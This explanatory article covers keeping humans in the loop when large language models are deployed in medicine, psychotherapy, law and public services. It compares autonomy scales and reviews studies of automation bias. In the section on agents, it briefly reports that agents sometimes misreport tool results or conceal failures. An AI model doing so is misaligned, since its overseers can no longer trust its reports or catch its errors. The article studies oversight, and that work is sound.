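# Human-in-the-loop deployment of large language models, and the staged handover of control from assistive tool to autonomous system

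## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

A human is in the loop when an automated system cannot act until a person has approved what it proposes. Hospitals, therapy services, law firms and public agencies increasingly say they use large language models this way, with the model drafting and a person checking. These models are the programs that generate text for chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of these organizations plan to check less as their confidence grows, handing decisions over to the system in stages. How much is lost in the handover depends on what the person was actually doing before it.

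In an invented but ordinary case, a patient who has taken the same tablet for high blood pressure for three years has eight left and asks for a renewal through her clinic's website. A system built on a language model reads her record, asks about dizziness, new medicines and recent readings, and concludes that she can have ninety more tablets.

With a human in the loop, the model's conclusion is a draft. A physician checks it against the patient's record and approves or rejects it. The pharmacy receives nothing until the physician approves it, so the patient has to wait if the physician has gone home.

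With a human on the loop, the system sends the prescription itself. The physician sees it on a screen with the day's other prescriptions and can cancel it. If she does nothing, the patient gets the tablets.

When the human is out of the loop, the system sends a patient's prescription renewal without a clinician supervising it. Someone may later read a sample of that month's renewals and change the system's settings, but this could only help future patients, because the prescription has already been sent.

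### Where the lines run

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a human "in" the loop from one "on" the loop by asking whether the process would yield a decision without her contribution. If it would not, she is in the loop, and her role is constitutive. If the system decides by default and she can only prevent, change or override the decision, she is on the loop, and her role is corrective. By this test, a physician whose sign-off is compulsory is in the loop, however routine signing has become. If a prescription renewal goes out at six o'clock unless she strikes it from a list, she is on the loop, even though one well-known scale of automation treats approval and a timed veto as neighbouring levels.

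Baum and Laux also count a weekly audit of logs as a delayed form of on-the-loop control. A narrower definition is safer for anyone a decision affects. It reserves "on the loop" for someone who watches cases and can still step in, and it classifies a system that people only audit in samples as "out of the loop".

Whether the label applies also depends on which decision is meant. In Baum and Laux's example, a car may need the driver's confirmation to change lanes, choose its own route unless the driver objects, and brake in an emergency faster than anyone could react. Likewise, a pharmacist is in the loop for dispensing tablets but may have had no part in the decision to prescribe them. A clinic could therefore truthfully say that its process has a human in the loop even if nobody reviews the step the patient is worried about.

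Engineers often choose the human's position based on how much time there is to make decisions. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), approval suits discrete actions with long gaps between them, supervision suits decisions that come too fast for a person to approve individually, and full autonomy may suit a machine that cannot communicate regularly with its operator. By that rule, the renewal should have a human in the loop, since eight tablets leave time for a physician to review it. The speed of the task does not explain the pressure to remove her.

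### Four powers of a reviewer

A physician who clicks "approve" four hundred times in a morning is in the loop on any causal definition, but she can protect people only if she has information, time, competence and the authority to refuse.

To have enough information, the reviewer needs to see the patient's record as well as the model's account of it. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, expects the reviewer to consider all the relevant data. Baum and Laux explain why by distinguishing people who form a judgement alongside the machine from people who form it through the machine. If the model's summary leaves out an abnormal potassium result, a physician who reads only the summary will probably agree with the model, and her agreement will be worth very little as a second opinion.

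Of the things a human reviewer needs, time is the easiest to take away without announcing it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has collected cases in which human checks failed. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes content moderators who must judge a flagged post within seconds. Its self-assessment list, *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), offers two remedies: a maximum workload per shift and no other duties during review.

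A competent human in the loop understands both the subject and the system. Judges and police officers in the Basque Country presumably knew their own work well, but many reportedly lacked the training to interpret scores from a tool they used to assess the risk of severe partner violence. Some followed its recommendations without critical evaluation. Similarly, a physician can know hypertension thoroughly without knowing which mistakes a particular model tends to make.

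A person can have formal authority to override a system but no practical ability to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Client advisers could formally override the result, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. The advisers had what Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call "pseudo-options", choices that only seem to make a difference, like a stop button that doesn't work.

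Sterz and colleagues list slightly different conditions: causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation and of what would help), self-control, and fitting intentions. Causal power corresponds roughly to authority, and epistemic access covers both information and competence. Self-control includes the ability to keep paying attention, which depends partly on time. Fitting intentions fall outside the four powers, but Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why they matter. The scheme ran from 2016 to 2019 and matched tax data against welfare claims to find supposed overpayments. Employees had the theoretical power and the understanding to override the automated debt notices, but management rewarded volume, and many notices went out without proper review. A reviewer needs all four powers for the role to be real, but an employer can grant them and still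 reward people for not using them.

European law nearly matches this list. For high-risk systems, *Article 26* of the EU's AI Act requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *Article 14* adds that these people must be able to interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system. Neither article names time as a requirement. A regulator could interpret "support" to include time, but a deployer in a hurry could just as easily interpret it to exclude time.

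### The other meaning of the phrase

Computer scientists also use "human in the loop" for people who help to build a system. Annotators label examples or mark the better of two answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they preferred. Baum and Laux complain that the same phrase covers both such an annotator and a manager who could in theory override an automated hiring recommendation. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) had already distinguished two purposes for people in the loop, improving a system's accuracy and regulating its behaviour.

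This difference matters to the patient because feedback in training changes how the model tends to answer everyone but does not stop any particular prescription. It happens away from her case, possibly months earlier. A vendor that advertises a product "developed with physicians in the loop" may have employed excellent physicians to grade sample answers, but none of them will see her renewal. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that indiscriminate talk of loops lets people present a system in the best possible light, much as greenwashing does for a polluter. They think the phrase should not reassure anyone about the decision systems that now dominate. That may be too sweeping, but it is a sound reason to ask who the human is and which loop they are in.

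The two roles can also merge when a developer trains the next version on a clinic's approvals and corrections. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn of a feedback loop. If tired reviewers approve poor drafts and the developer treats each approval as a mark of quality, the next version is trained to produce poor drafts.

### Why a language model's output is hard to review

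A large language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from massive amounts of text. It consists of billions of adjustable numbers (Triantafyllidis, Segkouli and colleagues, 2025, *Large Language Models for Cardiovascular Disease, Cancer, and Mental Disorders*). Training sets those numbers so that the program gets better at predicting the next word in a sequence. To answer a question, it predicts a word, adds that word to the text and predicts again. Further training makes the answers more useful, and developers can connect the model to a search engine or a drug database. But prediction alone does not check sentences against the facts.

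A language model's mistakes are harder to notice because they read as well as the rest of its output. Invented content that a model presents as fact is usually called hallucination. A tired human's bad note often has visible flaws, such as gaps or a dose that makes no sense, but a model can report a blood-pressure reading that nobody took in a perfectly composed sentence. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users treated fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

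A language model's output is also open-ended. An older risk-scoring program gave the physician one number to accept or dispute, whereas a language model may give her four paragraphs that have no single correct version and may mislead by omission. Checking them properly can mean rereading the whole patient record, which the system was supposed to spare her.

A model can also answer the same request differently on different runs, because the software around it commonly picks each word with some randomness from among the likely candidates. A physician who tried fifty test cases before launch may have seen only one of the possible answers to each. Published accuracy figures are of limited help to her. In the cancer studies that Triantafyllidis and colleagues reviewed, models agreed with tumour boards, the specialist panels that plan treatment, in up to 70% of cases with real patient data and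 up to 95% with fictional patients. Those figures come from different studies, and the literature search ended in May 2025, so they are weak evidence about today's models. They are still a reason for caution about test results from invented patients.

The model itself also changes, because many deployers rent one from a vendor that updates and retires models on its own schedule. The EDPS checklist calls for reassessing the oversight protocol whenever the system is updated, because a change in its logic can make the reviewers' earlier training obsolete. For example, a physician who has learned that the old model overlooked kidney disease will keep checking closely for it, even though the new model may handle kidney disease well and make mistakes about pregnancy instead.

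Keeping a human in the loop becomes harder when the model can act. Developers build an agent by wrapping the model in ordinary code, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call a harness in *Agentic Large Language Models*. The harness lets the model use other software, take in the result and carry on without waiting for a person. An agent handling the renewal might open the record, query an interaction database, write the prescription and transmit it. Each step can fail in its own way, and Mitchell and colleagues note that agents sometimes misreport what a tool returned or conceal failures. If the clinic makes the physician approve every step, the stream of requests can lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. If she approves only the final prescription, she has to trust the agent's account of the earlier steps.

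### What makes a sector sensitive

For deciding how much human review to keep, a sector is sensitive if mistakes can cause severe or irreversible harm, the people affected cannot easily refuse, and the law places special duties on the professionals involved. Medicine and psychotherapy clearly meet all three conditions. Law and public administration do too, though the harm there is more often the loss of a home, an income or a legal case than an injury.

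The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* lets officials score the harm a decision could do. The score takes account of how long the effects last and whether anyone can reverse them, and the resulting impact level determines which safeguards a department must adopt. An older version, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, described decisions with little or no impact as "reversible and brief" and those with very high impact as "irreversible and perpetual". The blood-pressure renewal shows why such a scale has to consider the individual case as well as the type of task. For most patients, a wrong renewal can be corrected at the next appointment. But some common blood-pressure drugs can injure a foetus, so the same routine request is near the irreversible end of the scale for a patient who has recently become pregnant.

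A person's ability to refuse a chatbot depends on the alternatives. A shopper who dislikes one can go to another shop, but a welfare claimant has only one welfare office, and a patient with eight tablets left may have only one clinic that will see her this month. Such people cannot protect themselves by going elsewhere, so the reviewer has to do more to protect them. Physicians, therapists and lawyers typically hold a licence they can lose and owe duties of care and confidentiality to the people they serve. A vendor's software has no licence, so handing their work over to it raises the question of who is responsible for those duties.

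### Why deployers want less review, and why others resist

The deployers' main argument is about reviewers' time. If reading a draft properly takes two minutes, ten thousand renewals a month need more than 330 hours of physicians' time. The model may have saved the typing, but each renewal still waits for a reviewer, and so does a patient who runs out of tablets on a Friday evening. The delays are worst at clinics that cannot hire enough physicians. The EDPS observes that organisations typically install automated decision systems to make decisions faster, and a compulsory human check removes part of that gain.

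Many practitioners regard keeping a human in the loop as a starting point. Almost all the people interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that it is the current default, and many expected a move to having a human "on the loop", in a supervisory role. One interviewee, discussing the energy industry, spoke of building up confidence and then seeing how to "incrementally release the human". Utah's AI prescribing programme applies much the same idea to medicine.

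A more pointed argument against human review is that deployers often introduce a system because they expect it to outperform human experts and then, as Sterz and colleagues remark, put those same experts in charge of catching its errors. If the reviewer adds delay and catches little, removing her does no harm. Sterz and colleagues found mixed research on how much reviewers catch.

Opponents of reducing human review can accept much of this but argue that, if review fails because reviewers lack time or authority, a deployer could provide both. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who rarely intervene lose the skill and awareness they would need in an emergency, so each reduction in review weakens the supervision that remains. Under the EDPS checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly should not be in production at all. A system that meets this standard will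 give its reviewers few errors to find, and so little practice at finding them. Together, these points give little support to the idea that a vigilant person can make a mediocre system safe.

Some resistance to removing the human has nothing to do with error rates. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* includes a defence-surveillance case in which national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, however capable the technology becomes. A patient may similarly want her physician to decide, even when the machine would have reached the same answer.

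## What stages lie between an assistive tool and an autonomous system?

Engineers began grading the steps between manual work and full automation long before anyone had a language model to supervise. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, examined how a person and a computer might share control of a remotely operated undersea vehicle and its mechanical arms. Their scale has ten levels, and many later scales borrow from it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave it the form that people now usually cite:

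1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. It acts, then always tells the person.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if she asks.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if it decides to.
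10. It decides and acts on everything and ignores the person.

The line separating a human in the loop from a human on the loop falls between levels five and six. From level seven upward, the software acts before the person hears of it, so she can step in only if she is watching and can still cancel the action. An agent that forwards only the cases it rates as doubtful comes close to level nine. With such an agent, a physician would hear about a blood-pressure prescription renewal only if the software flagged it.

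A single level can leave out most of what the computer does. In one clinic, a model collects the patient's record, summarises it and recommends a renewal, and the physician approves it based on the summary. In another, the physician reads the whole record herself before she looks at the recommendation. Both clinics are at level five. Parasuraman and colleagues would distinguish them because they rate four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic. The first clinic has automated the gathering and most of the analysis, so its physician checks the model's recommendation against a summary written by the same model.

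Parasuraman and colleagues advise designers to choose a level of automation for each function mainly by how it affects the person's performance, and then to weigh reliability and the consequences of errors. They point out that automating part of a job changes the part left to the person.

The best-known scale is SAE International's standard J3016, which defines six levels of automation for cars. At level zero the driver does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking. The car controls either steering or speed at level one and both at level two, while the driver keeps watching the road. At level three the car drives itself under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over when alerted. At level four the driver need not be ready as long as those conditions hold, and at level five self-driving is not limited to certain conditions.

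Designers of other systems have copied the short numbered series of stages used for driving automation, which ends with no human driver. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) cites driving as its model for four stages: assisted agents, collaborative agents, supervised autonomy and governed autonomy. In the last stage, the agent works largely alone, within written policies and with a record that people can audit. The paper illustrates the stages with an agent that answers customers' emails, but does not test it in use.

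### Three stages for psychotherapy

*Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare* (Stade, Stirman and colleagues, 2024) proposes three stages for the use of LLMs in psychotherapy (assistive, collaborative and fully autonomous) and compares each to a kind of vehicle.

An assistive model resembles a car's emergency braking or lane-departure warning. It does small, concrete, low-risk jobs, such as collecting intake information, giving patients basic explanations of their condition, suggesting edits to a therapist's text messages, summarising worksheets and drafting session notes. In cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, the running example used by Stade and colleagues, an assistive model might chat with the patient to collect last week's sleep diary, so that an ordinary session can start sooner. The drawback is that the therapist now has to supervise the software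 as well as treat the patient.

A collaborative model is closer to adaptive cruise control. It takes the lead in proposing treatment plans and content, which the therapist selects from or adapts. For insomnia, it might summarize the patient's sleep diary, explain why the patient should spend less time in bed, and draw up a sleep schedule. The therapist reviews all of this before discussing it with the patient. Stade and colleagues expect problems if the drafts need so much correction that they save no time, or if an employer responds to the tool by giving therapists more patients and therapists stop checking the drafts.

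A fully autonomous therapy model is like a driverless car. It would assess the patient, choose a treatment and deliver the whole course without a therapist tailoring the content or seeing it first. It could also write the notes, book appointments and process bills. Stade and colleagues warn that such a system could give inappropriate care or miss information, above all a risk of suicide.

They call the collaborative stage "human in the loop", but it covers two different arrangements. In one, the therapist edits each message before it goes out. In the other, a chatbot runs the conversation while a provider monitors it and steps in when necessary. By Baum and Laux's test, the therapist is in the loop in the first arrangement and on the loop in the second. A clinic could therefore stop approving each message before it is sent and still be in the collaborative stage.

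### One worksheet, three stages

Patients in cognitive behavioural therapy often fill in worksheets between sessions. In an example from Stade and colleagues, a patient is testing the thought "I'm unlovable" and writes, as evidence for it, "I've always felt this way". A helpful comment would explain that evidence means facts and ask her what the facts are. Applied to that comment, the three stages divide the work like this:

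| Stage | Who proposes the comment | Who decides on it | Who delivers it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | The therapist, helped by the model's summary of the worksheet | The therapist | The therapist, in the session | The therapist, by comparing the summary with the worksheet |
| Collaborative | The model, in a draft | The therapist | The therapist, after editing | The therapist, before the patient sees it |
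| Fully autonomous | The model | The model | The model | Nobody beforehand, perhaps an auditor later |

Suppose the patient has also written at the bottom of the worksheet that everyone would be better off without her, and the model misses it. At the assistive stage, the summary omits the line, but the therapist still has to discuss the homework with the patient and may well open the worksheet. At the collaborative stage, the therapist receives a sensible draft reply about facts and feelings, and she will catch the omission only if she reads the worksheet as well. At the autonomous stage, the patient receives the reply directly, and no person reads the line that evening.

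The homework tool that Stade and colleagues describe does not fit neatly into any of these rows. It would answer the patient in real time while she fills in the sheet. *Toward Responsible Development and Evaluation of LLMs in Psychotherapy*, a June 2024 policy brief by Stade, Stirman and colleagues, lists such feedback among the assistive and collaborative uses that already exist or soon could. Yet a therapist cannot approve a real-time reply before the patient reads it, so the model does this small task alone. The three stages combine how much of the therapy a model handles with how closely anyone supervises it, but a tool can handle little of the therapy and still have little supervision.

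Stade and colleagues write that progression through the stages "may not be linear". They think structured treatments, such as exposure therapy for a specific phobia, could reach a given stage earlier than treatments that depend on open-ended questioning. They also list skills that models lacked in 2024, including reading a patient's fidgeting, repairing a damaged relationship with the patient and deciding when to end treatment. They expected models that handle images and sound to fill some of these gaps eventually, but they leave open whether full automation is the right goal for mental healthcare.

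A stage describes a division of labour, so it cannot tell a clinic whether a particular product is good enough to use. For that purpose the policy brief offers the READI framework, short for "readiness for AI deployment and implementation", which has six criteria:

- Safety: the application helps to prevent dangerous behaviour and shows no extreme traits of its own.
- Privacy and confidentiality: it discloses health information only with the patient's authorisation and lets her see her own.
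- Equity: it works equally well for different groups and responds to their cultures.
- Engagement: it holds patients' attention neither too little nor too much.
- Effectiveness: it reduces symptoms and improves people's lives.
- Implementation: it fits into clinical practice at a reasonable cost.

Stade and colleagues try the READI criteria on an imagined chatbot for depression. It detects signs of suicidality and protects patients' data, so it does well on safety and privacy. But nobody has shown that it works better than no treatment, and its high daily use suggests that it may be too engaging. A company that looked only at usage figures would consider it a success. The researchers recommend applying READI before large-scale deployment and again afterwards, since both the technology and its setting change. A gate between stages would also need a pass mark and criteria that become stricter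 as supervision decreases, but their brief provides neither.

### Five roles for the user of an agent

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents by what is left for the user to do. It illustrates the levels with a hypothetical example in which only the user's role changes. The agent has the same model and tools each time, and the user always asks it for an account of how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

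As an operator, the user plans the work and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms, completes lines of code and summarises a report when she clicks a button. As a collaborator, she edits the agent's plan, does the data analysis herself and leaves the reading to the agent. She can take over the agent's share at any moment.

At level three she becomes a consultant. The agent leads and asks her which literature to pursue. She can comment, pause it and request changes, but she may have no way to take over the work or edit it directly. As an approver, she hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants her consent to a consequential action. As an observer, she can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch that stops everything, but she cannot correct a single mistake and let the rest continue.

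The detail about controls is the most useful part of this scale because buyers can check an agent against it. For example, an agent advertised as collaborative should have a button for taking over.

Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. That can be another AI agent, so an agent at level four may be getting its approvals from software. The definition also fits professional work poorly. When a patient asks a clinic's website for more tablets, she is the user, but the physician's approval is the one that matters. Anyone applying the levels to medicine or law would have to define the roles around the professional, then ask separately what the patient or client can see or stop.

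Their central claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to ask before every step, or let a modest one work alone on a simple, well-defined task. They also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to act on an intention and which depends partly on an agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unwatched has high autonomy and little agency. A cautious deployer can therefore take tools away from an agent as an alternative to adding reviewers.

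Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" based on the levels. A developer would submit its agent to an outside body, with evidence that the agent behaves at a stated level and no higher. The body would run its own tests and certify a maximum level for that agent in a specific environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent were given a new tool or used in a new setting.

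The test they sketch does not fit well with their main claim. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then adds human involvement until the agent reaches a chosen success rate, and assigns the level based on how much help it needed. But the amount of help an agent needs depends largely on its capability. The test shows how much autonomy the agent could handle on the test tasks, and a clinic might sensibly allow it less.

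### Five levels of skill, and the case against the car

Schuster, Plessen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Are Coming*, grade systems by a different measure, therapeutic skill. The five levels of their taxonomy for psychiatry, psychotherapy and counselling differ mainly in how long a system can keep track of a case.

A system at the knowledge level answers exam-style questions and explains conditions. At the elementary level, it can carry one technique through one session, such as helping a patient question a gloomy belief. At the integration level, it connects techniques over several weeks and forms a basic picture of the case, but it often stops when something is ambiguous and needs continuous human oversight. A system at the saturation level could conduct most of a standard course of treatment over months, calling in a therapist for crises, ethical questions and unusual patients. A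 system at the mastery level would handle nearly every case, including rare ones, but Schuster and colleagues regard this level as purely hypothetical with current technology.

Homework feedback ranks at nearly the same level on this scale whether a therapist reads every reply or none of them, because it takes the same skill either way. Managing homework assignments is one of the skills that can qualify a system for the elementary level.

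Schuster and colleagues also suggest placing systems on two axes, one for technical autonomy and one for clinical effectiveness. A system might carry out every technique correctly and still help patients less than a human therapist, because outcomes also depend on motivation, expectations and the therapeutic relationship. They expect formats that involve a therapist to stay more effective for the foreseeable future, based on research on internet-based therapy. But a fairly simple program that works with patients on its own may still do some good.

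The reasons given for rejecting the driving analogy differ in strength. One is that driving and conversation involve different kinds of information. A self-driving car may collect a terabyte of sensor data an hour and must react within milliseconds. An hour of conversation produces far less than a gigabyte, but it is hard to interpret because words are ambiguous and a patient's meaning may emerge only over months. This difference may help predict how soon the machines will work, but it has little bearing on who should control them.

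Schuster and colleagues make a better argument when they compare patients with passengers. A level-four car is meant to let the person inside be a passive passenger, but therapy needs the patient to take an active part, so a system that made her passive would defeat the purpose. They propose aiming instead for "agentic guidance capability", roughly the ability to get people to act for themselves, which they think may matter more than full autonomy.

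The analogy also produces odd rankings. Level-four taxis such as Waymo's can call on a remote operator when a situation is unclear. Schuster and colleagues remark that, by that logic, guided internet therapy already has a form of level-four autonomy, because it treats people with very little human support. Yet most of these programs are rather static, so a scale that ranks them near the top is measuring how few staff they need.

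Any staged handover also depends heavily on measuring success, which Schuster and colleagues note is hard to do in psychology with stable or objective metrics. A car collision is obvious the same day, but a course of therapy that slowly makes someone more isolated may leave no event to count. A therapy system could build up a clean record simply because its failures are hard to see.

Schuster and colleagues still use five steps. They criticize the three stages of Stade and colleagues as too coarse and based more on a metaphor than on tests of psychiatric skill. That description seems fair, but the three stages do make the therapist's role central, and a clinic deciding who reads the worksheets needs to know that role first.

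### Is it a ladder?

A deployed system can have different levels of autonomy for different tasks. A therapy service could let a model send appointment reminders by itself, require approval for homework comments, and pass any mention of self-harm straight to a therapist, so no single number on a scale would describe the whole service. Even within the homework task, the model may gather and analyse all the information without making any decisions, which is why the four functions of Parasuraman and colleagues are still useful after a quarter of a century.

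A system's capability limits how much autonomy a deployer can reasonably consider giving it, but the deployer may have other reasons to give it less. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, describes a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues in which higher levels of autonomy become achievable as AI grows more general and more capable. Yet even if a model writes excellent comments on patients' homework, a clinic might hold them for a therapist's approval because it wants her to know what her patients have been writing.

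Scales that number their levels upwards towards full autonomy, or call the last level "mastery", make the highest level look like the goal. The people who design these scales are often more cautious. Feng and colleagues state that more autonomy does not simply mean a better agent, and they suspect that the risks of their fifth level outweigh the benefits in most cases. *Defining AI Agents* observes that taxonomies include fully autonomous agents although none is yet in operation, a claim that depends on how strictly one reads "fully". A scale of autonomy levels cannot establish whether a deployer should ever aim for the highest one.

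According to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), designers had traditionally given each task either to the person or to the machine. Intermediate levels of automation were meant to keep the operator involved, so that she would understand the situation and cope better when she had to step in. On this view, it can be sensible to keep a system at a collaborative stage.

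More automation often reduces human control, but a single line from manual to automatic implies that it always does. Software that highlights the worksheet sentences each draft comment is based on is an exception, because it automates more of the analysis and makes the draft easier for the therapist to check.

Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have argued about frameworks that divide automation into levels. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports on a journal issue that opened with David Kaber of North Carolina State University questioning the assumptions behind these frameworks.

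Defenders of levels reply that rules need shared categories. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites the SAE levels as proof that a scale can serve as a basis for both regulation and industry practice where safety is at stake. It adopts the five user roles of Feng and colleagues to help sort companies' in-house agents by risk, with stricter controls at higher levels. In aviation, *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors design standard, had already listed automation levels from high to low. Without some common scale, a hospital comparing two products would have to rely largely on each vendor's own definition of "supervised".

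Autonomy scales can also be roughly mapped onto one another. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five levels for programming work and matches each to an approximate range on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

This is a good argument for having one scale, but there are now many, and they use the same words for different things. Morris and colleagues use "consultant" for an AI that a person calls on for help, while Feng and colleagues use it for the person whom the AI consults. "Level three" could mean a car that drives itself while the driver stands by, an agent that leads a project and asks for advice, or a therapy assistant under continuous oversight. A regulator that licensed a system "up to level three" would have to specify which scale it meant, which task the license covered, and who could stop the system.

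## Do human reviewers catch the model's mistakes?

Reviewers catch some of a model's mistakes, miss many others and occasionally change a right answer to a wrong one. Whether review does more good than harm depends largely on how often the model is wrong and on whether the reviewer has relevant knowledge the model lacks.

The problem is older than language models. When engineers automated chemical plants and cockpits, they usually kept an operator on hand for emergencies. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that this operator gets whatever tasks the designer could not think how to automate, mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

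People are bad at sustained monitoring. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay effective attention to a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working.

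Taking over is difficult for other reasons. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. She also has to step in when the plant is behaving strangely, which takes more skill than running it normally. And she may not know what has been happening in the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A physician who opens a flagged prescription renewal for a patient she has never met has no similar chance to prepare.

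Bainbridge also anticipated an objection raised by Sterz and colleagues, that deployers ask people to catch the errors of a system meant to outperform them. She called such monitoring "an impossible task". The objection is strongest when the reviewer has only the information the machine has. A physician need not be the better prescriber overall to catch a misread potassium result or remember that the patient mentioned trying for a baby.

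### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when available evidence contradicts it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured this bias. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a standard category of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had invented the suggestions, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

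Inexperienced readers chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even they failed to correct more than half of the wrong suggestions. The experimenters had primed the readers to trust the system and then made it wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so these figures are a poor guide to everyday practice.

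Other errors are easier to catch. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drug treatment in a tenth of cases.

Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with a language model in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary medical references. Half of the physicians had access to the unaltered recommendations, while the other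 half had access to a version in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six.

Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning in the answers without knowing which group each answer came from. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

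These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those cases, the second group would have been right in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors. Some participants also didn't look at the advice. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

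The trial had no group of physicians working without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. It was also small, and three wrong answers in six is an unusually high error rate. But the physicians had more than twelve minutes per case on average and had just taken a course on how such models fail. A clinic that relies on two minutes of review and a training video is probably too confident that its physicians will catch the model's mistakes.

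### When the advice is right

A reviewer can also fail by ignoring the model when it is right. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 alongside their usual references, and half had only the references. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

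The researchers also ran GPT-4 on the same cases without a physician, using a prompt they had refined beforehand. Its median score was 92%. Physicians with access to the model lost most of its advantage over physicians working without it.

The trial gave physicians a chatbot and left them to decide what to ask it. They were not given the model's best answer to approve, so the result does not prove that doctors make good models perform worse, though people often cite it that way. A third of the physicians in the model group had never used a chatbot or had used one only once. The model's own score comes from three runs through six cases. GPT-4 is also long superseded, so the exact gap matters less now than the finding that access to a capable model did not by itself improve decisions.

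Nearly all such trials use written cases with the facts already assembled. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) instead tested suggestions that appeared during a spoken consultation, while the physician was still questioning the patient. It also reports a sign of overreliance and supports the view that a model's clinical value depends partly on how its suggestions fit into the physician's reasoning.

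*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which statisticians usually call small.

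The average combines two opposite results, and the difference matters for any handover. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One set of experiments in the collection used the same design for different tasks. Accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews was 73% for the AI, 55% for people, and 69% for the two together. With photographs of birds, it was again 73% for the AI, but 81% for people and 90% for the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

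If that is right, a reviewer may greatly improve the results of a mediocre model and then worsen those of a better successor, even if she works in the same way. This does not settle what a clinic should do, because most of the experiments involved choosing from a fixed set of options, whereas drafting a therapist's reply is open-ended. In the smaller group of tasks that involved creating content, the combinations did slightly better than either alone, though the gain could have been due to chance. The participants also included students and online workers, who had less reason than a physician to care about the answer.

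An article in Medical Economics suggests algorithm aversion as one possible explanation for the losses. People with this tendency override advice even after hearing that it is more accurate than their own judgement. About 75% of studies on the subject have found it, and the article describes it as strongest among highly trained experts. The same physician can therefore trust advice too much in some cases and too little in others.

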